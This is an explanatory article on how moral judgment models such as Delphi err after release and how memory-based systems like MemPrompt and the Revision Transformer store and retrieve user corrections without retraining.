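# Correcting an AI system's moral judgments after release with a memory of user feedback

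## Moral judgment models and the errors found after release

A moral judgment model is a language model that takes a written description of a situation and returns a verdict on it, such as "good", "okay" or "bad". Researchers build these models to find out how much of everyday morality a program can learn from examples, and sometimes to keep other software, such as a chatbot or a game-playing agent, from making harmful choices. A model that misjudges a description will usually misjudge it again, because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay fixed after release. One remedy that doesn't change the weights is to store users' corrections in a separate correction memory. When a similar situation comes up, the system adds the matching correction to the text that the model receives.

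### Delphi and its training data

The best-known moral judgment model is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put on a public website in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that accepts free text. For example, it returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Each verdict combines a label, which is positive, negative or discretionary (meaning that the choice is up to the person), with a short phrase such as "it's rude" or "you shouldn't", which adds nuance. Delphi also accepts general claims, such as "women cannot be scientists", and returns agreement or disagreement.

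Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, in a version called UNICORN that had already been trained further on commonsense questions. The developers wanted that extra training because moral judgments often depend on plain facts. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the same work, gives the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing what a live wire does.

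Delphi's moral training used the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations. The developers compiled it from existing datasets and left the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged. They took the idea of learning from cases from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for people's shared moral sense in their verdicts on many particular cases. With this approach, the developers did not have to choose a set of principles, but Delphi also has no written list of principles that someone could amend when a verdict turns out to be wrong.

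Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset. It supplies 971,620 of the 1,164,810 examples in which Delphi must judge a described situation, and all of the roughly 478,000 general claims. Its roughly 104,000 situations come from two Reddit forums (one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly), the *Dear Abby* advice column and a collection of short everyday stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations. Each is a one-sentence everyday principle that judges an action, for instance that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

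Annotators then described the rules along 12 dimensions, including whether the action is good or bad, how much social pressure surrounds it, whether it is legal, and which moral category it falls under. The categories come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people care about when they make moral judgments, and form five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. A single record can therefore hold a verdict, a moral category and a rule of thumb, which makes the data useful for testing repairs. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, had no live users to object to their model's verdicts, so they supplied the category or rule from the record as if a user had typed it.

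It is harder to establish whose judgments these are. The Norm Bank's judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The public release of Social Chemistry 101 leaves out the annotators' demographics, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses gender, age and income figures requested from the dataset's creators. The paper covers 400 of the dataset's rules of thumb, 100 from each source, each labeled by 50 annotators. Having 50 labels per rule at least shows how much people disagree about it, which a single label cannot show.

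### What users and outside researchers found

Delphi scored 92.8% on Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 60.2% with no examples to imitate and 82.8% with thirty. Delphi's 92.8% is an average of crowdworkers' ratings of whether its phrases were plausible. On the stricter test of choosing the correct label from three, Jiang and colleagues report 80.4%, or 93.5% if "positive" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether something is good or merely okay, which few users would bother to dispute.

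Other errors are much less excusable, and the developers list several in the 2021 paper. The model judged practising drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 pm but "rude" at 12:30 pm. It judged that killing a bear or a cute bear was wrong, but it got the case of an "ugly" bear wrong. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Performing genocide was "wrong", but adding "if it creates jobs" made it "okay". According to the developers, this last kind of error occurs because innocuous wording that usually accompanies good actions can flip the verdict on a terrible one.

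The public found many more errors, having sent Delphi over four million queries by the time of the revised paper. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it reasonable for a parent to spend $15 on the children's Christmas presents, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. The website carried a disclaimer within days of the release, and visitors soon had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

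Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), three researchers at the National Research Council Canada, examined Delphi more systematically in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, though they could access it only through its website. They adapted questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and for many of the statements they wrote ten different wordings to average out the effects of phrasing. Those effects were still large. Delphi disagreed with the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society, but also with the claim that such an action may be wrong. The statement that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition scored 3.5 out of 10, while the nearly equivalent statement that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures scored 10.

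Delphi's questionnaire answers also did not always match its judgments of specific cases. It rejected every questionnaire item that allowed harming someone for a greater good, but it answered "It's ok" to the trolley problem, in which pulling a switch kills one worker and saves five. It answered "not ok" to pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose, and to eight other cases of sacrificing one person for several. Fraser and colleagues then tested 16 descriptions of behaviour that is odd but not immoral, such as putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Delphi labelled 11 of them "wrong" and none discretionary.

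Despite this inconsistency, they found a pattern. Delphi's answers favored care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity, much as young, liberal, highly educated Westerners do, and most of the annotators seem to have been such people. A change to one verdict shows why this matters for correcting the model. An early version of the website answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but version 1.04 answered "It's acceptable". The update reversed the verdict for every user at once, in a country where, according to a Pew survey they cite, 39% of people thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. Everyone would agree that drumming at 12:30 is no ruder than at 12:15, but any "correction" on abortion is one side's view, and a correction memory would store both kinds of correction in the same form.

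Some critics doubt that these models are worth repairing. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no model of this kind is safe at any accuracy. They object in part to the data, which mixes moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though that is a health matter, and gave the same "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee as for a pregnant woman. Their deeper objection is that people work out ethics through continuing debate, which an average of opinions from one population at one time cannot replace, and that a model that returns a verdict tells people what to do, whatever its developers intend. The developers reply that Delphi only describes common moral beliefs, as an opinion survey does, and that nobody accuses the World Values Survey of imposing the views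 it reports. That comparison seems weak, because a survey gives the share of people on each side, whereas Delphi gives only a single verdict.

 

A verdict such as "it's wrong" doesn't show readers that other people disagree, as survey results would. Talat and colleagues also worry that automated verdicts close off debate. A system that changes its verdicts after users object would partly address that worry, but it would not settle who is responsible for the verdicts.

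In their 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. With the wording "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. The developers also found gaps in Delphi's knowledge of other cultures. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive. The developers conclude that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority for everyday ethical decisions.

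### Why leave the weights alone

Developers can try to fix such errors with more training, as Delphi's developers did with Delphi+, but training is slow and expensive. The original run on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours on specialised Google hardware, which a research institute can afford occasionally but not for every reported error. GPT-3, the model in MemPrompt, has 175 billion weights, about sixteen times as many as Delphi, and Madaan and colleagues regard retraining at that scale as prohibitive.

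Moral errors are harder to correct than most factual errors because moral norms differ between societies and change over time. Smoking in enclosed spaces, for example, was once ordinary in much of the world. Retraining a model changes its judgments for every user, and the new judgments become outdated as norms continue to change. A correction stored in memory can take effect immediately and, in principle, apply to only one user.

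Developers could also try to change only the few weights behind a wrong answer, a technique called model editing. Madaan and colleagues argued in 2022 that such edits altered unrelated answers in ways nobody could control, whereas a stored correction affects only the inputs to which the system adds it. Madaan and colleagues expected memory to serve as a buffer between training runs, weeks or months apart, rather than as a permanent substitute for training. The collected corrections would then go into the next version of the model.

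### The repair loop

To reuse a correction, a system needs some way to tell that two situations are alike. The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Treating the lists as arrows and dividing by the product of their lengths means that only direction affects the result. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The maximum is 1, when the two arrows point the same way.

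The model must also be able to use a correction without any change to its weights. MemPrompt does this with few-shot prompting, in which the developer places a few solved examples before the new question and the model continues the pattern. With *k* examples, the input is *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, followed by the new situation, where each *x* is a situation and each *y* is its verdict. Some of MemPrompt's examples include a correction beside the situation, which gives the model a pattern to follow when it receives a real one.

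Suppose a user enters "practising drums at 12:30 pm", gets "rude", and objects that noise in the middle of the day is fine. The system stores an entry with the situation as its key and the correction as its value. Some weeks later, another user asks about practising the trumpet at 1 pm. The retriever, the component that searches the memory for similar situations, finds the drum entry. If the similarity score is above a set minimum, called the similarity threshold, the system adds the correction about midday noise to the model's input. If the correction works, the model returns "okay" for the trumpet. MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer, both from 2022, are the two main systems that work this way.

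The idea is much older than language models. Madaan and colleagues credit the artificial intelligence researchers Roger Schank and Christopher Riesbeck, who wrote in the early 1980s about failure-driven reminding, in which a program records a failure and its circumstances, then retrieves the record when similar circumstances arise. Case-based reasoning, which grew out of this work, solves a new problem by finding an old one and adapting its solution. In a correction memory, the language model adapts the old solution to the new problem.

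The approach relies on an assumption that Madaan and colleagues state: a fixed model will make similar errors on similar inputs, so the correction for one should suit the other. Delphi's record gives some reason for caution. It made its error about the drums at 12:30 but not at 12:15, although a needless reminder about midday noise would do no harm there. The bear examples are a harder case because Delphi rightly gave opposite verdicts on killing a bear to save a child and killing a bear to please a child, which differ by only one word. A retriever that matches on overall similarity could easily fetch the correction for one when the user has asked about the other.

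## What the user corrects: the verdict, the category or the principle

A user who thinks a verdict is wrong can give the right one, but that covers only the case at hand. A correction memory reuses feedback on later cases, so the kind of feedback matters. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a situation annotated with a moral category (fairness), a rule of thumb ("If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs") and a judgment ("You should"). A user could correct a model with any of these, or could add a fact the model missed.

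| Correction | What a user might say about running a blender at 3 a.m. | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| New verdict | "It's bad." | The right answer |
| Moral category | "It is about harm." | Which concern on a fixed list applies |
| Rule of thumb | "It's rude to make noise while people are asleep." | A principle that covers the case |
| Sentence of context | "The neighbors' bedroom is behind that wall." | A fact about the situation |

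Madaan and colleagues tested answer corrections only on factual questions, and they assumed an expert user who knew every answer. When GPT-3 got a question wrong, the system stored the question with its true answer and later added the most similar past failures to the prompt as solved examples. A question about where Scott Fitzgerald went to college, for example, came with one about Otto Frank's college. A stored moral verdict would work the same way, as a precedent, but the model would have to infer the reason for the earlier verdict.

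A rule of thumb supplies the reason for a verdict, and often the verdict too. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, asked crowdworkers for rules general enough to cover several situations. Rules that apply to the same situation can support different verdicts. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", their examples include the rules that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. Choosing between them largely determines the verdict. In the prompts that Madaan and colleagues print, the rule appears without its judgment, for example as "getting into food fights with people", so the model has to decide whether that is good or bad.

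Categories are even shorter. MemPrompt splits the five pairs of moral foundations theory into ten categories, so "care" and "harm" are different answers. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) make the same split in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* and call the categories "virtue- and vice-oriented". A user who picks "harm" over "care" therefore also hints that the action is wrong.

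It is less clear how well models distinguish the two sides, such as care and harm. For each of 23 models, Li and colleagues averaged the internal activity over typical cases of each category, then compared the averages by cosine similarity. Care and harm had a positive similarity in 18 of the models, and authority and subversion in 21, so most models represented these opposites as related. But this result concerns how models represent descriptions of actions, and a model might still respond well to the word "harm" in its input.

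Adding a sentence of context is the correction that depends least on the user's moral opinions. In one of MemPrompt's examples, John has started "using again" after his mother's death, and GPT-3 describes the question as being about spending money. The user replies that it is about drug use. Anyone who knows the expression can make that correction, whatever they think of drugs.

### MemPrompt's understanding statement

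Madaan and colleagues point out that people who already know the right answer have little reason to ask a model for it. A system that took corrections only from such people would also get them from an unusual group of users. MemPrompt therefore has the model output two things for each situation *x*: a verdict *y*, and an understanding statement *u*, which is a sentence giving what the moral question is about. The user can object to *u* without taking a view on *y*. The process has five steps:

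1. The prompt opens with a few solved examples. In one, a cat has fallen asleep on someone who wants to get up. The example gives the question as being about "waking up an animal because you would like to move" and the answer as "It's okay".
2. GPT-3 continues the pattern for the new situation and so produces both *u* and *y*.
3. The user reads *u* and, if it looks wrong, types a correction, *fb* (for "feedback").
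4. The system stores the pair (*x*, *fb*) as an entry, without the model's mistaken *u* or its verdict.
5. When the retriever matches a later situation to this entry, the system adds *fb* to the model's input. In the solved examples that include a correction, *fb* and *u* are word for word the same. The pattern leads GPT-3 to repeat the correction as its new understanding and then give a verdict that fits it.

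In the paper's example, the situation is "Turning my blender on at 3AM". GPT-3 labels the question as being about authority and answers "It's bad". The user replies, "No, it is about harm", and the system stores that reply with the situation. The verdict was already right, so the correction changes only the reason for it. This can still help, because a wrong reason can lead to wrong verdicts in other cases. A model that treats noise at night as a matter of authority might accept it if the landlord has given permission, even though it would still wake the neighbors.

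Even here, the user's correction is debatable. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of authority that includes respect for "privacy, peace, and order". GPT-3's first reading of the blender case was reasonable by that definition.

People often disagree about such labels even when they agree on the verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items from an existing ethics benchmark. When these annotators judged an everyday action wrong, they also marked which of ten moral principles it violated, such as harm, truthfulness or promise-keeping, and they could mark several. The overlap between two annotators' answers is the number of principles both marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. If one marks harm and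 the other marks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/2.

The human annotators agreed on 88% of verdicts across the whole benchmark, but their average overlap on everyday actions was only 0.42. The overlap between people and models was 0.35, even though the three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority's verdict 88–89% of the time. In one item, someone says that they don't have to pay cash at the toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

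Machidon and colleagues' annotators all had a broadly Central European background, and the annotations of a more varied group might well have overlapped less. Two users could easily store different categories for the same blender even if neither made a mistake like reading "using again" as spending money.

### Correcting the reading without knowing the verdict

MemPrompt's central claim is that users can correct the model's understanding of a question, *u*, without knowing the answer, *y*. This is plainly true of the word puzzles that Madaan and colleagues also tested. Someone who asks "what is akin to fast?" knows that they want a synonym, even if they can't think of one. GPT-3 almost always solved these puzzles once it understood the question correctly.

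Some moral misreadings are just as obvious. In one situation, a 20-year-old describes forgetting simple spellings and bumping into things. The system output that the question was about "wanting to kill yourself" and that the answer was "bad". The dataset labels it as a question about seeking medical attention, with the answer "good". If a user corrected that misreading, the verdict would probably change too. In a sample of wrong understanding statements from the rule-of-thumb task, half were of this type, in which the model focuses on an unimportant detail.

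The category task gives less support to the claim. Madaan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.36 between the accuracy of the understanding statements and the accuracy of the verdicts. If this is the usual (Pearson) coefficient, either one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be weak partly because some verdicts differ only slightly. For example, the system judged teaching a child a musical instrument to be "good" and the dataset labeled it "okay", a mismatch that is little evidence of whether the system had understood the question.

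Still, a user can't reliably tell from the understanding statement whether the verdict is right. Madaan and colleagues warn that the model may give a wrong statement with a correct answer, or the reverse, and so mislead the user about whether there is an error. They add that such cases were rare in their tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.36.

There is also some doubt about what the category task measured. The paper describes GPT-3 as choosing from the ten categories, but the prompt printed for that task contains free-form phrases such as "playing hooky every once in awhile" and none of the ten categories.

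*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people examine a model's reasons independently of its verdict. Each of the 800 participants saw an image, a short scenario, a model's verdict and the reasoning behind it. In most cases the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. Participants reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39% when it left out a necessary step. They also reported an error 15.5% of the time when the researchers had not planted one.

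Participants' trust in the system depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict (correlation 0.82), and those who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). The second correlation doesn't show which came first, since finding an error could also make someone agree less. Confident wording further reduced error reports without increasing agreement or trust. A one-sentence understanding statement is easier to check than a chain of reasoning, so MemPrompt's users might do better at finding errors. But a statement can name a real concern and omit a more important one, and most participants overlooked similar omissions. Users may also mostly correct the reasons behind verdicts they already dislike, in which case the verdict still influences which reasons they correct.

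### The simulated user

Madaan and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because the corrections came from a program simulating a user. When GPT-3's verdict was wrong, the program supplied the category or rule of thumb recorded as correct in the dataset. Real users don't report every error, so a setting called the clarification probability made the program stay silent some of the time.

Every correction was therefore guaranteed to be right. The program also compared each verdict with the correct answer to decide when to give one, whereas MemPrompt is meant to work without a user who knows all the answers. The program would not have corrected the blender example, because the verdict there was already right.

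Feedback from real users is often much less complete. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large collections of chatbot conversations using a scheme that divides complaints into four types: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. Only an error report that includes the fix is ready to go into a correction memory.

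Silence is hard to interpret too, because users rarely gave praise in these conversations. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and Liu and colleagues found on inspection that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests.

Liu and colleagues then used the content of complaints to produce better answers and trained a model on those answers. This helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It compares revisions made with and without feedback, including revisions of some answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged so that the complaint was sure to concern a real fault. Feedback helped a great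 deal, but the language model grading the revisions often failed to identify the answer that had actually been fixed.

That is good evidence that accurate complaints are useful and that automatic grading can hide their value. But tests with deliberately damaged answers or simulated users can't show how often people complain accurately. Both studies are also about chatbots in general, where faults are often easier to establish than in moral verdicts.

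### How much a correct category helps

Even if users always chose the right category, the verdict might not improve much. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a different kind of system. They trained language models with one to four billion weights to decide whether a chatbot's reply was morally wrong and, if it was, to rewrite it. For replies that contain no openly offensive words, the training examples answer five questions: what actions the reply mentions or implies, what their consequences are, which moral foundations are involved, why the reply deserves its judgment, and what to change. The language model DeepSeek wrote these answers. For each reply, it received the correct foundations and judgment and had to explain them.

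Chen and colleagues then replaced the moral foundations predicted by one of the trained models, a version of Llama with three billion weights, with the true ones from the dataset. The model's score for moral judgments rose from 0.656 to 0.676. They take this as evidence that the model uses the foundations when it makes a judgment. For a correction memory, the small size of the gain seems more important. If the score is simple accuracy, having the right categories every time removed only about one error in seventeen, and the model still got about 32% of cases wrong.

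This may underestimate what category corrections can do. The replacement makes no difference where the model's prediction was already right, while MemPrompt stores corrections only for cases that went wrong. Unlike MemPrompt's ten categories, the six foundations in this study (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) also don't indicate whether a reply respects or violates the foundation. MemPrompt's category corrections raised accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points. The models and data are too different for a direct comparison, but some of that gain may have come from words like "cheating" and "betrayal", which reveal the verdict.

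A fuller explanation helped much more. Chen and colleagues also added their trained model's diagnosis to the input of other models, whose weights they had not changed, as a correction memory does. These models had to revise biased answers, such as naming Thomas as the person who is good at math when the question gave no information about anyone's ability. With a diagnosis that covered actions, consequences and foundations, a Llama model with eight billion weights gave unbiased answers to 90% of the gender questions. With an ordinary step-by-step explanation from a model trained on the same data, the figure was 62%. This suggests that users should say what the action leads to and why that matters, rather than only name a category.

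### FBNet and the trained corrector

Explanations of this kind are harder to reuse if they are tied too closely to one case. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) had already faced this problem in *Learning to Repair* with FBNet, the forerunner of MemPrompt. FBNet repairs scripts, which are lists of steps for everyday goals, such as seeing an alligator at the zoo. It does not make moral judgments. An existing model wrote the scripts and made commonsense mistakes. In the alligator script, it allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" to happen in either order.

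The user corrects a script by giving general advice, such as "Get in a car before driving". A second model, the corrector, receives the faulty script and the advice and predicts a specific edit, which may add, remove or reorder steps. Ordinary code then applies the edit, and the system stores the advice for use on similar scripts. The corrector was a T5 model with 11 billion weights, trained on 843 examples, each with a faulty script, advice and the right edit.

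Tandon and colleagues collected each correction in four forms, from the most specific to the most general. One script for ironing a shirt began with putting the shirt on. The most specific correction was to remove that step. The second was that the step was wrong, the third was that the script had you ironing a shirt "while it's still on your body", and the most general was that holding a hot iron against the clothes you are wearing will burn you. Tandon and colleagues got the most general form by asking crowdworkers to explain the error as if to a five-year-old, much as Forbes and colleagues had asked for rules of thumb that would teach a five-year-old how to behave. FBNet used only this form, which is the hardest to turn into an edit but the most likely to apply to other scripts.

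With advice written for the script it was correcting, the corrector predicted exactly the right edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without advice. Tandon and colleagues estimate that the 38% would rise to about 70% if equivalent edits counted. When they supplied advice from an unrelated script, the exact-match score fell to 3%, so the corrector was using the content of the advice.

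Very general advice was sometimes too vague for the corrector. One script included walking to the locker room twice, and the advice was "you can't go where you already are". The corrector changed the order of the two steps instead of removing one. The crowdworkers' advice was unusually reliable because they could see a reference script while writing it, much as MemPrompt's simulated user had access to the right answers.

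MemPrompt dropped the corrector and the examples needed to train it. GPT-3 reads the correction in its prompt and produces a new answer, so developers can apply the method to a new task by writing a few solved examples. Producing a new answer suits moral verdicts, since a verdict like "It's bad" has no steps to edit. But FBNet's edits showed exactly what the advice had changed. In MemPrompt, the clearest sign that the model has used a correction is the new understanding statement, which may just copy the correction.

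## Finding the stored correction that fits a new situation

A stored correction has no effect until the retriever finds it for a later situation. MemPrompt's retriever relies on the assumption that a fixed model makes similar errors on similar inputs, which Madaan and colleagues write as

*x*ᵢ ~ *x*ⱼ ⇔ *fb*ᵢ ~ *fb*ⱼ

As before, *x* is a situation, *fb* is its correction, and "~" means "is similar to". The double arrow combines two claims. Read from left to right, it means that similar situations need similar corrections. If this is false, the retriever will fetch corrections that don't apply. Read from right to left, it means that situations that need similar corrections are similar. If this is false, the retriever will miss some corrections that apply.

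Both claims hold well enough for MemPrompt's word puzzles. "What is akin to fast?" and "what is akin to pretty?" have nearly the same wording, and a user who wants a synonym would correct the answers to both in the same way. Ordinary embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.9 were enough to retrieve corrections that helped about 97% of the time.

Many moral situations involve the same principle but are described in very different words. Madaan and colleagues give the examples of someone who hands in a false time sheet and someone who is at a party but tells their parents they are studying. Both are about lying to authority, but the descriptions share almost no words. In another of their pairs, Tom hates skating because he has no sense of balance, and Jordyn is trying to get better at soccer. The dataset attaches the same principle about practicing more when you want to improve to both.

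General corrections apply to more situations than specific ones, but a search by wording is less likely to find them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* takes two situations from Social Chemistry 101, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", which share the category of authority and subversion. A category correction stored for one could help with the other, whereas a rule about hiding drug use from parents would fit only the situation about smoking weed.

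Situations described in similar words can also call for different verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reproduces four test sentences from an ethics benchmark in which someone claims to be justified in expecting a boyfriend to take them to dinner, each giving a different reason. The benchmark counts the claim as reasonable if it is the couple's anniversary or the speaker's birthday, and as unreasonable if the boyfriend's brother has died or the speaker has cheated on him. Suppose a user has stored the correction that partners should make an effort on special occasions. A search by wording would probably retrieve it for the speaker who cheated, where it supports the wrong verdict.

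Better embeddings may not solve this, as evidence from mathematics suggests that current ones still match texts by wording. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 competition mathematics problems for the original versions of 500 reworded ones. The collection also contained decoys, which kept a problem's wording but changed the mathematics. When the rewording was heavy, neither of two commercial-grade embedding models ever ranked the right problem first. In one case, a problem that differed from the query only by a flipped inequality sign scored 0.860, while the true equivalent, with its variables renamed, scored 0.821 and came fourth.

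The decoys make that test unusually hard. But Rashid and Kellis also searched records of simulated household tasks, which contained no deliberate disguises. They counted a match as right only if it followed the same procedure with a different object and a different container. The best of three embedding models ranked such a match first 11.0% of the time, compared with 14.1% for random picking. The models tended to rank records that mentioned the same objects higher.

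People have a similar weakness. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey of cognitive science and language research, reports that experiments have repeatedly found that surface similarity affects which analogies people recall, even though they prefer analogies based on shared relations.

### MemPrompt's two retrievers

Madaan and colleagues first tried to train a better measure of similarity. They wanted a function *f* that would turn situations into embeddings, so that two situations would get similar embeddings whenever their corrections were similar. For each pair of training situations, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) was

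*L* = (cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)) − cos(*fb*ᵢ, *fb*ⱼ))²

The first cosine compares the two situations and changes as *f* improves. The second compares the two corrections and is the target. Suppose the similarity between the time-sheet and party situations starts at 0.2, and the similarity between their corrections is 0.95. The loss is then (0.2 − 0.95)², or about 0.56, and training should push the two situations closer together. If this worked, a plain search for the nearest stored situation would find the party when someone asked about the time sheet.

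The function didn't work because its training was unstable. Madaan and colleagues say this happened because very different situations can have the same correction. When data is limited, the training examples cover too few of the ways this can happen, and the problem gets worse as the corrections become more specific.

More data might not have helped much. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* reports training BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, to sort situations into two broad groups of moral categories. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 did not improve its performance on new situations from Social Chemistry 101. More data did keep raising accuracy on a comparison task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A larger model might do better, but the result fits Madaan and colleagues' explanation.

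Their second retriever, GUD-IR (short for "generated understanding for explainable information retrieval"), compares corrections with corrections. It works in three steps:

1. A T5 model reads the new situation and writes a rough guess at the correction that a user would give.
2. The retriever compares this guess with all the stored corrections and picks the closest.
3. If the match is close enough, the system adds the stored correction, rather than the guess, to GPT-3's input.

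For the time sheet, the guess might be "lying to your boss", which is much closer to a stored correction about lying to authority than the time sheet is to the party. A clumsy or partly wrong guess still works if it is closer to the right correction than to the others. Developers can also read the guess, so if the system retrieves something absurd, they can check whether the guess or the search was bad. That is hard to do with an embedding made of hundreds of numbers.

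On the task with rules of thumb, GPT-3 scored 34.4% without any memory. MemPrompt scored 38.5% when it searched the stored corrections by wording, using ordinary sentence embeddings, and 45.2% when it used GUD-IR instead. About three-fifths of the total improvement therefore came from replacing the retriever.

This improvement required training T5 on situations paired with their corrections. Madaan and colleagues also fine-tuned the embedding model that compares the guess with the stored corrections. Their claim to improve the system "without retraining" is therefore true only of GPT-3, the model that gives the verdicts. Training T5 takes far less compute than training GPT-3, but a developer who starts with an empty memory has no pairs to train it on.

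The training data may also affect whose corrections the retriever finds. T5 learned to make its guesses by training on rules written by Social Chemistry 101's crowdworkers, so the guesses will tend to resemble their principles. If a user's correction rests on a principle that those crowdworkers rarely mentioned, such as a religious duty, GUD-IR will probably find it less often. Madaan and colleagues did not test this, because their simulated user took every correction from the same dataset.

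### The Revision Transformer's rule

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Revision Transformers*, built a system that needs no trained retriever. The model that answers is T0, a relative of T5 that can follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. An existing embedding model compares the new question with the entries in memory. The system has two settings, the similarity threshold *t* and the maximum number of entries *c*, and it follows this algorithm:

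1. Compute embeddings for the new question and for every entry.
2. Keep the entries whose cosine similarity to the question is above *t*.
3. If more than *c* entries remain, keep only the *c* most similar.
4. If no entries remain, ask the user for a correction and add it to the memory.
5. Place the kept entries before the question and let T0 answer.
6. If the answer is wrong, ask the user for a correction.

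Friedrich and colleagues normally set *t* to 0.875 and *c* to 1, so T0 receives at most one entry. This keeps the input short but can exclude the right entry. In the mathematics test, the right problem was often among the ten highest-ranked candidates but not first, so a system with *c* = 1 would not have given it to the model.

The request in step 4 is a useful feature that MemPrompt lacks. An empty search shows only that the memory contains nothing similar, although Friedrich and colleagues describe it as a sign that the model is uncertain. T0 answered 63% of the test questions correctly with no memory, so many of these requests would probably concern verdicts that were already right. A close match that doesn't fit the new situation is more worrying, because step 4 then never happens. For example, if the memory contains the anniversary dinner and someone asks about the dinner after cheating,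 the search returns the anniversary dinner as a close match.

They also suggest showing the user the closest entry when its similarity falls below the threshold, and letting the user decide whether it applies. This would take less effort than writing a new correction, and a person would judge the cases where cosine similarity is least reliable.

In a small case study of the rule, Friedrich and colleagues asked T0 three questions with and without the entry "Aircrafts pollute the environment" in the memory.

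| New question | Similarity to the entry | T0's answer without the entry | T0's answer with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do aircraft pollute the environment? | 0.94 | No | Yes, they are a major source of air pollution |
| Are aircraft bad for the environment? | 0.90 | No, they are good for it | Yes, they are bad for it |
| What is the fastest way to travel to New York? | 0.69 | A direct flight | To fly |

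With a threshold of 0.875, the system would add the entry to the first two questions but not the third. Friedrich and colleagues added it to all three to test the system without a threshold, and T0 ignored it when the question was about speed. They take this as a sign that the model can act as a second check on relevance. The evidence is weak because it is one example with an obviously irrelevant entry. A misleading entry that looks relevant would be a harder test.

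### Setting the threshold

A high similarity threshold keeps out irrelevant entries but leaves more questions without any entry. Friedrich and colleagues found that T0's answers were more accurate when the retrieved entry was more similar to the question, but that overall accuracy fell when they raised the threshold.

The reason is that overall accuracy averages two groups of questions:

*A*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) · *a*(*t*) + (1 − *p*(*t*)) · *b*

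Here *p*(*t*) is the share of questions that get an entry at threshold *t*, *a*(*t*) is the accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the accuracy on the rest, which T0 answers without help. Raising *t* increases *a* but lowers *p*. As *t* approaches 1, almost nothing in memory is similar enough to use, and the system performs like T0 alone.

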